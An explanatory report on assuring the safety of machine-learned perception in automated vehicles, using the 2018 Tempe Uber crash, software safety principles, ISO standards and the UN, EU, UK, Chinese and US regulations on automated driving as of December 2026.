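# Safety assurance of AI in automated vehicles: how research, standards and regulation fit together

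## Why learned perception is hard to assure with ordinary software rules

Automated vehicles drive themselves for part or all of a journey. The hardware and software that does the driving is called an automated driving system (ADS), and it has to work out what is around the car before it can steer or brake sensibly. Developers now give much of that work to learned perception, meaning components that turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a description of the surroundings. Engineers train these components on examples instead of programming them rule by rule. Safety assurance means giving good grounds for believing that an automated vehicle is safe enough for the road. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software in aircraft, trains and cars, but their methods fit learned perception badly, in ways that a well-documented crash from 2018 illustrates.

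### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running the company's experimental ADS. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and there was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes almost moment by moment how the software perceived her.

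| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
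| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian. It used labels to predict where objects would go, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane and that an "other" was stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's tracking history. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the adjacent lane. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

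With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software recognised an emergency, then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in that delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then, the hardest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, so the design called for an audible alert and a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

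The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The discarded history, the missing goal and the one-second delay were engineers' design choices. A careful design review could have caught them, and Uber later changed all three. But engineers could not have fixed the trained classifier's wavering between labels by correcting a faulty line of code. NTSB treated such errors as something a developer should expect and guard against with further layers of protection.

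### Levels, domains and the driving chain

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 systems help with either steering or speed and level 2 systems with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and the term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to these levels. A level 3 system may ask a person to take over. A level 4 system operates within stated conditions and must bring itself to a safe state without help. A level 5 system has no such limits on where it can drive.

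The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for perception, because the human is no longer responsible for checking what the software detects. A takeover request is little help when the software misreads a scene without detecting the error, because it will not issue one. SAE levels depend on the roles that the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

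The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic conditions in which it is designed to drive. The Uber crash in Tempe happened within the system's ODD, which covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

In the ADS, perception builds a model of the scene from sensor measurements, prediction estimates where everything in the scene will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Errors at each stage carry over to the next. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes how this happens even when the software is only working out where the car is. Satellite positioning becomes unreliable near tall buildings, and motion estimates from camera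 images can go wrong in crowded scenes, so the software has to weigh several imperfect sources against one another. In Tempe, the error began in perception and grew in prediction, so the road appeared clear at the planning stage.

### Training, recall and precision

To train a perception network, developers give it many images or lidar scans in which people have labeled the objects. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output closely matches the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The developers then run the network on test data kept out of training to see how well it handles new scenes.

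Developers summarise the result with recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Suppose the test data contain 200 pedestrians and the detector reports 190, of which 180 are right. Recall is 180/200, or 90%, and precision is 180/190, or about 95%. The developers can raise recall by lowering the confidence required for a detection. The detector might then find 196 of the 200 pedestrians but make 280 reports, which raises recall to 98% but lowers precision to 70%. The other 84 reports are false, and any of them might make the car brake unnecessarily. Uber's one-second delay was a crude response to this trade-off between missed objects and false detections.

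Average recall can hide poor performance on a small group. In the first setting, the detector missed 20 of 200 pedestrians. If ten of the 200 were pushing bicycles and the detector missed eight of those, recall would be 20% for that group and about 94% for everyone else, but still 90% overall. Recall also depends on what counts as a detection. The Tempe software tracked an object at the woman's position until the crash. A tester who accepts any detection in the right place would score that as a success, while one who also requires the right label would score it as a failure throughout.

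### The 4+1 principles and the trained network

Standards for safety-critical software differ between industries in vocabulary and detail, but *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies five principles that they share. These are called the "4+1" principles because one applies across the other four. Learned perception makes all five principles harder to satisfy.

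Under Principle 1, safety requirements must address the ways in which software can contribute to a hazard, in terms concrete enough to check. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of infusion pumps that read one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who enters 10 mL per hour gets 100. A requirement to prevent that error is easy to write, but one for a pedestrian detector is much harder. "Detect every pedestrian within 80 metres" leaves "pedestrian" undefined, and developers turn to machine learning largely because they cannot define the word in terms of pixels. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Whether a perception error is hazardous also depends on the rest of the system. In the Tempe crash, the label that flipped between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would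 have done much less harm if the prediction software had kept the tracking history.

Principle 2 requires engineers to preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. That intent was lost in the software of the Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993. An A320 must not deploy its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air, and engineers had defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway. Only one gear carried weight and its wheel slid instead of spinning, so the software, working exactly to specification, kept both systems from deploying. Two people died. Investigators could at least trace the problem to the 12-ton condition. With a neural network, engineers can break down "detect pedestrians" only as far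 as requirements for distance, lighting and training data. The training algorithm determines the rest, and no single network weight represents a part of the requirement that a reviewer could check against the original. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) addresses this problem for an automotive perception component.

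Principle 3 is that the software must meet its requirements. For conventional code, testers can often group inputs that the program handles in the same way and try a few from each group, and for the most critical parts they can prove properties mathematically. Neither method works well for learned perception. Two images that look the same to a person can produce different outputs, so passing a test on one image is weaker evidence that the software will handle similar images correctly. Mathematical proof has succeeded for decision-making, such as obstacle avoidance, but Antonante and colleagues point out that for perception it would need a workable model of the physical world. Assurance therefore depends heavily on testing. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability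 Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

Principle 4 covers hazards that the requirements never mentioned because the design itself created them. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it until a restart cleared the fault from memory. When the backup failed too, the software started using the broken accelerometer again. Analysts could have found this flaw in the design by asking what happens after a restart. A trained network offers far less to analyse in this way, so engineers have to experiment to find the circumstances in which it fails. Burton and McDermid expect that in systems this complex, some of those circumstances will always remain unknown.

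The last principle, "4+1", is that confidence should be in proportion to the software's share of the risk. Standards usually apply it through integrity levels, which require more rigorous development and checking as the risk rises. The 777's primary flight computer, for example, got triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. Rigour is much less closely linked to safety for a neural network, because a team could review every line of its training code and still end up with a detector that cannot recognise a woman with a bicycle. Adding a backup system is another way to satisfy the principle, and it carries over better to networks. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so less has to be proved about the software. Uber's car had a similar backup in Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber switched it off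 whenever its ADS was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The principles are still valid statements of what an engineer has to show, but the usual way of showing it fails for learned perception. Principle 4 looks the hardest to satisfy. More test data will narrow the uncertainty about a measured error rate, but it cannot produce a list of the situations nobody thought to measure.

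### Faults and insufficiencies

Car makers deal with two sources of danger separately. One is malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from these malfunctions. A memory fault that freezes the camera picture, so that the car drives on using a stale image, is a functional safety problem. The remedy is to detect the fault and switch to a backup or stop the car.

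Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) gives an example from 2017, when Volvo began testing in Australia. Its engineers had trained their system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but the system failed on kangaroos, which account for 90% of the country's collisions between vehicles and animals. No component was faulty, so no fault detector would have raised an alarm. The kangaroo was a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a latent weakness into hazardous behaviour. Engineers can respond by adding data, using a different sensor or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD).

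The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, like Volvo's trouble detecting kangaroos, involved a perception system that performed inadequately without malfunctioning. Most of the difficulties in applying the 4+1 software safety principles to learned perception also arise without a malfunction. Functional safety covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so a vehicle can have an impeccable functional safety file and a dangerous perception system. ISO/PAS 8800, which is newer than the functional safety standard ISO 26262, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

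### Who has to be convinced, and by whom

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits that claim into smaller ones and justifies each, so critics can see which step to challenge. Assurance evidence consists of the test results, analyses, data audits and field records that support the argument. A recall figure becomes assurance evidence only when someone states which claim it supports and why the test data resemble the roads where the vehicle will drive.

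The law determines who reviews the safety argument and when. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must assess and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. UN Regulation No. 185 follows this system. It is part of the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies with federal standards and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards if a defect comes to light. Those standards contained nothing specific to automated driving systems when NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its guidance, with a possible chapter on safety cases, but according to the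 regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs the guidance remains voluntary.

Regulators, standards committees and researchers must make all this work together, but each group is waiting for the others. Regulators decide what a manufacturer must show, but they have avoided saying how. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the UN's technical regulation centres on the safety case and sets no single performance threshold. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the rules as technology neutral. Neutral rules cannot specify how much pedestrian recall is enough, so approval officials look to standards committees for agreed methods. The committees, made up largely of industry and technical experts, can only write down methods that researchers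 have shown to work, and they need to know from regulators what legal use their text will have. Researchers need committees to settle what to measure, and they also need data from real vehicles. Companies seldom volunteer this data, but regulators can demand it; Uber's second-by-second record of the Tempe crash, for example, is public because federal investigators asked for it.

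## Establishing what the law requires before and after a vehicle is sold

Anyone assembling safety evidence for an ADS needs to know who will review it, what those reviewers can demand and whether sales can begin before the review is finished. The answers vary by country. New UN rules come closest to a common set of requirements, but their legal status is less settled than some news coverage suggested.

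### One vote, two legal texts

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body that writes international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it approved two texts on automated driving with the same technical core. The draft UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing from Inside Global Tech, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, while a GTR is a template that each country decides whether and how to turn into domestic law.

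The GTR is finished. Twelve parties, among them the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for it on 24 June, and the meeting record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists three abstentions: Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts WP.29.)

Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to respond. Unless more than one-fifth of them object in that time, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, but UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which does not fit this procedure. Enough objections to block the regulation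 look unlikely, given how warmly the main car-producing countries welcomed it. But any country can still stay out by telling the UN that it disagrees or does not intend to apply the regulation from the start.

The wording of both texts may also change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted them has asked for authority to amend them in at least two rounds, with final proposals due by January 2029. A team starting a safety case now for a vehicle launching in 2029 may have to satisfy an amended version.

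Mutual recognition makes the first approval unusually important. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked during the drafting whether an authority that merely accepts another country's approval also needs the competences that the regulation expects of approval authorities. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval needs them. This spares small countries from building up expertise that few people have. It also means that if one authority misreads a weak safety case, the vehicle can enter every other market that recognises the approval.

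### The competent and careful driver

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the central two-part requirement from the January draft. An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk, and it must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, an ADS that reacts faster than any person and never gets tired, but often fails to recognise people pushing bicycles, might outperform a good driver over a year of ordinary traffic and still expose those people to unreasonable risk.

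British courts use the phrase "competent and careful" to decide whether a person drove carelessly. A court considers one past event and asks what a sensible driver would have done, whereas a manufacturer has to apply the same idea to thousands of situations, most of which have not happened yet. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, in a draft passage on the phrase, treats it as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may combine approaches, and the draft does not presume that any one of them is better.

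This leaves a lot open. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian who is crossing its lane on a dry road. If a competent driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about 18 metres before the brakes come on and another 17.9²/(2 × 7), or about 23 metres, before it stops. The driver therefore has to recognise the danger at least 41 metres away, 2.3 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the distance is about 50 metres.

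The slower reaction time sets a weaker benchmark for an ADS, because the hypothetical human driver hits pedestrians whom a quicker one would have avoided. A manufacturer could defend either reaction time, but it must also decide when that time begins. In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop with either reaction time. It is much harder to establish when a careful human would have noticed her, at night and away from a crosswalk, and a comparison with human performance depends largely on that.

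### What the manufacturer has to hand over

Both UN texts require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning its organisation, processes and responsibilities for safety over the product's life. An auditor examines this system, so the review covers the company as well as the vehicle. This is sensible because no track test of Uber's car would have revealed the organisational weaknesses that the NTSB criticised.

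The manufacturer must also present a safety case to the authority or its designated assessor. The evidence comes from three kinds of testing:

- Virtual tests can cover many variations of a scene cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation tools are credible. A simulated low sun that does not wash out the camera image as a real one would, for instance, gives false comfort about perception.
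- Track tests use a real vehicle and real sensors in a scene that the testers control. They can repeat a dangerous crossing exactly, but only a limited number of times and usually with dummies instead of people.
- Road tests bring in circumstances that nobody planned. Rare dangers turn up seldom, however, and testers cannot call them up on demand.

Inside Global Tech notes that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This may be the most valuable part of the review for learned perception, because a detector's test score means little if the team did not think to test it on the objects that confuse it.

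The texts mostly do not set a fixed test. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as UNECE recorded in March 2026. This approach has a good reason behind it. If regulators published a fixed list of test scenes, developers could train a network until it passed them, and the result would reveal little about how it handles any other scene. The drawback is that two competent authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, with no threshold to settle the matter. On balance, the choice seems right for systems that nobody can specify completely, but it places a heavy burden on assessors.

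OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, are content with that arrangement. At the June meeting they praised the combination of a safety case with established international standards, which they said would ensure high levels of safety and leave room for innovation. They also acknowledged that technical issues remained.

One of those issues is whether animals count as "other road users". An expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals' interests, proposed adding them to the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so a manufacturer that overlooked kangaroos, as Volvo's engineers once did, would have trouble defending its scenario analysis. Some experts still worried that the new definition might oblige an ADS to respond to insects. The experts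 postponed the question to a later meeting. Definitions like this affect what perception engineers must train a detector to find, because duties towards "other road users" apply to whatever the definition includes.

After sale, the manufacturer must monitor how the ADS performs and report significant safety events to the authorities. The vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to amend the GTR so that visual images would be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version. Seven seconds would have covered the whole perception sequence in Tempe, but images alone would not have explained that crash. Investigators also needed the labels and predicted paths that the software had assigned to the woman. Engineers who want to learn from failures of learned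 perception should plan to keep such internal data whether or not the law requires it.

### Where machine learning appears in the UN rules

The UN duties apply to the ADS as a whole. A manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely, whether it uses trained networks, hand-written rules or both. The draft GTR did, however, contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. The industry associations CLEPA and OICA asked for changes to that statement in *ADS* (2025), a December paper subtitled as a clarification of it.

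WP.29 dealt with the subject more directly in a separate paper without regulatory force, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The paper defines AI-based systems in vehicles and recommends that developers consider safety, security, environmental performance and effects on society. It also recommends that a software update involving AI not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer resumes certification.

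That last recommendation fits a later UN document, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes between retraining a network centrally and letting it learn while customers drive. In regulated safety systems, the developer retrains the network centrally. This produces a new software version that needs fresh validation and assessment before release under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates. An approval therefore applies to one fixed network, which makes the evidence much easier to judge than if each vehicle kept learning and behaved slightly differently, as is possible in principle.

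Nobody approves a pedestrian detector separately, so the manufacturer has to explain how the detector's recall supports a claim about the whole vehicle. The UN texts offer assessors limited guidance on what counts as good evidence for a trained network, although a UN working group on AI has begun listing machine-learning risks, from unrepresentative data to poor detection of failures.

### The European Union

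The EU had its own rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a fixed route between two hubs, and parking without a driver. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping covers automated systems that still need a driver available. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN Regulation into its type-approval system soon after adoption.

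The EU regulation defines risk as "unreasonable" if, for occupants and other road users overall, it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The UN benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The EU benchmark may be easier to meet, because actual human driving includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. An overall figure could also hide a transfer of risk, for example from passengers to cyclists. A manufacturer seeking both EU and UN approval would be wise to base its safety argument on the stricter comparison from the outset.

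The regulation's definition of "operational safety" is the most useful one for learned perception. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, and its examples include false or missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. This is close to SOTIF, and functional safety is defined separately. None of the definitions mentions machine learning, but an approval authority has a clear legal basis for asking about the typical failures of machine learning.

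The application form outlines what a manufacturer must submit. The manufacturer describes the ODD, the sensors, the maps and the software architecture. It states its acceptance criteria and explains how it selected scenarios, which must include normal traffic, critical situations and component failures. It also declares that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then assesses the ADS. The manufacturer must also report data from vehicles in use.

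The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that the tests listed in the draft of this regulation concentrated on how the ADS behaves towards other vehicles and did not adequately cover pedestrians and cyclists, even though the permitted uses included city streets. The objection is strong for perception, because cars are large, reflective and fairly uniform, while people on foot vary far more in shape and movement. Good results with cars are therefore weak evidence of good results with people.

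Until 2026, the risk was also limited because driverless vehicles could enter the market only through a small-series scheme, which allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to change this by adding detailed requirements for automated valet parking. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then allowed vehicles with such systems to be approved in unlimited numbers. Parking was a cautious place to start because the new rules cap its speed at 30 km/h.

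The parking rules do set specific tests for perception. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just past the end of a ramp. The car must stop for it and drive on once the path is clear. The system must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle ahead, a far more absolute requirement than matching a careful driver.

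The regulation defines the smallest relevant object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify what that is. On a literal reading, a company whose detector reliably finds standing children but not crouching toddlers could specify a standing child and pass. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may demand additional tests, so it could prevent this, but only if an official noticed that the definition had excluded some road users.

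### Why the AI Act mostly passes vehicles by

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains duties that one might expect to apply to a pedestrian detector. Developers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use, which a detector trained on the wrong animals lacks.

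Under Article 2(2), only a few articles of the EU AI Act apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. This limit covers AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the two main vehicle regulations. Lawmakers preferred to work through the existing approval system rather than make car makers satisfy a second one.

The AI Act indirectly affects vehicle rules through two amendments. Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858, the basic law on vehicle approval, and Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, the law on general vehicle safety. When the Commission uses certain powers under these laws to write rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. It does not have to apply them, so it might copy the data requirement into a vehicle rule, adapt it, or conclude that an existing test already serves the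 purpose.

The AI Act's indirect route has had little visible effect so far. The two Commission regulations of March 2026 rest on the powers that Articles 107 and 109 of the Act amend, but their recitals do not mention the Act. This is at least partly because the Act as adopted applied those articles only from August 2026. The next revision of the EU's ADS rules will be a better test of whether the indirect route has any effect.

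The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. Its main purpose for the AI Act was to postpone the high-risk duties, to as late as August 2028 for AI built into products. The postponement gives car makers little relief, because those duties never applied directly to type-approved vehicles. It also doesn't delay the safety evidence that vehicle law requires.

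### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government decides whether a vehicle passes, with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles that the Act requires it to write.

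Parliament set two aims for that statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim applies to the traffic system as a whole, so a vehicle that drives as well as a careful person could still work against it, for example by stopping so often in awkward places that other drivers take risks to get past.

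The benchmark was chosen after a long debate. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The consultation also covered how to distribute risk fairly and whether anyone could measure compliance. Both questions are still open for learned perception, where a good average can hide poor results for a small group.

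The government called for evidence on the safety principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Manufacturers therefore know the level of safety Parliament wants but have had to start work without knowing exactly how officials will assess it.

Responsibility continues after authorisation. Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can demand information and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. For a safety engineer, leaving an unfavourable test result out of the file could therefore have consequences well beyond a delayed approval.

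### China

China quickly turned the international text into binding law and added much of the detail that the UN had left out. It approved its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day that the UN sent out its notice on Regulation No. 185. The standard applies to cars, buses and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems. It takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The new standard does not cover automated parking, the first use that the EU opened to mass production.

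China's benchmark is nearly the same as the UN's. An ADS must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The big difference is how officials check compliance. *《智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), an announcement by China's industry ministry (MIIT), describes three layers of inspection. Inspectors examine the company's ability to assure safety, and they examine the safety file for completeness and robustness. An independent testing body then runs confirmation tests on a track, on the road and in simulation, following a national standard for each and using a uniform set of test scenarios.

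The ministry presents these scenarios as an improvement on the GTR, better suited to Chinese traffic and easier to put into practice. Uniform tests make results comparable and keep manufacturers from choosing scenes that their own detectors handle well. But they also bring back the risk that developers will train their systems for the tests. The Chinese system reduces this risk somewhat by also requiring the safety file and the company inspection, so a good test score is not enough by itself. Whether the combination works will depend partly on how far testers can vary a scene without warning. No vehicle type has yet had to pass under the mandatory rules.

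The standard also specifies what the vehicle must do when it can no longer continue. If the driver of a level 3 car does not respond to a takeover request, the ADS must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. It must turn on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate it until the vehicle has been restarted. Level 4 systems have similar requirements. Stopping at the roadside is much better than stopping in a fast lane, but the car has to find a gap in the next lane when its perception may have failed. A manufacturer will need evidence that enough sensing still works for the manoeuvre, or a reliable way to detect that it does not.

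### The United States

Under self-certification, NHTSA acts after vehicles are sold, when it can test them, investigate suspected defects and compel a recall. The federal standards still do not cover how well an ADS perceives or drives, so a company can truthfully certify a driverless car without showing that it recognises pedestrians. States fill part of this gap, as California does by requiring permits for testing and deployment.

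The main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report crashes in which an ADS was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report serious ones, such as those that kill someone, put someone in hospital or involve a pedestrian. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed over control just before impact.

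NHTSA has enforced the order. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after its reports on a San Francisco crash omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian. However, reports collected under such an order document harm and do not establish that a vehicle is safe. They can reveal a detector's weakness only after it has contributed to a crash, and even then a short report may not explain what the software detected.

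In January 2025 NHTSA proposed asking for more through AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for vehicles with an ADS. Companies that joined would have had to obtain independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management systems. The agency would have had an outside opinion on the evidence before many of the vehicles reached the road, and American assessors would have gained practice in judging such evidence. NHTSA later withdrew the proposal. A company with a poor safety case could have stayed out of the programme, but no other federal scheme would have made independent review routine.

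The agency's work on the standards themselves aims instead to remove obstacles to unusual designs. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise those on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lighting for vehicles without manual controls. Such changes are reasonable, since a driverless shuttle hardly needs windscreen wipers, but they add no evidence that the software can detect hazards in rain.

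The GTR could change this. NHTSA published its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) in January and asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. According to the notice, each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of a GTR into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The United States voted for the GTR in June, so it has a duty to start that process but not to adopt a binding rule.

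Congress could act sooner through the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for vehicles with an ADS. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it. For now, American developers write safety cases because investors, insurers, state officials, foreign regulators or their own engineers want them.

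The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What the manufacturer must show | To whom | When | AI components by name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (still a draft) | Audited safety management system, safety case and three kinds of test; at least competent and careful driving, without unreasonable risk | Type approval authority | Before sale, then reports from service | Draft of the parallel GTR had a statement on AI; separate 2024 considerations have no regulatory force |
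| EU (Regulation 2022/1426) | Overall risk no higher than with comparable manual driving | Approval authority or its technical service | Before sale, then reports from service | Not in the definitions; AI Act requirements can enter through later vehicle rules |
| Great Britain | Safe and legal driving with nobody monitoring | Government | Before authorisation and throughout use; full system planned for late 2027 | Not in the self-driving test |
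| China (GB 44721-2026) | Company capability, safety file and confirmation tests; at least the safety of a qualified and attentive driver | Inspectors and independent testing bodies | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 | Not in the ministry's announcement |
| United States | Compliance with federal standards, none of which covers ADS driving ability; crash reports | Self-certified; crash reports go to NHTSA | Certification before sale, reports after a crash | No |

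## Choosing the standards that apply and knowing what each leaves out

Suppose a level 4 shuttle carries passengers around a town centre at up to 20 km/h with no driver on board, and uses a neural network to find pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera. The manufacturer's safety case has to cover this detector, but the law mostly leaves open how to do this, so the engineers turn to standards. No single standard is enough, because the detector runs on hardware that can fail, it can miss people when nothing has failed, it learned its task from data, and it is only one part of the vehicle.

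| Document | Problem it addresses | What the team produces for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | Hazard analysis, integrity levels, safety requirements, test records |
| ISO 21448 | Missed or false detections without a fault | Triggering conditions, acceptance criteria, results for known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors that arise from AI and its training data | AI safety requirements, dataset requirements and analyses, verification report, assurance argument |
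| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of the whole ADS | The detector's share of the ADS safety case |
| UL 4600 | Gaps in a safety case | Answers to long lists of prompts |
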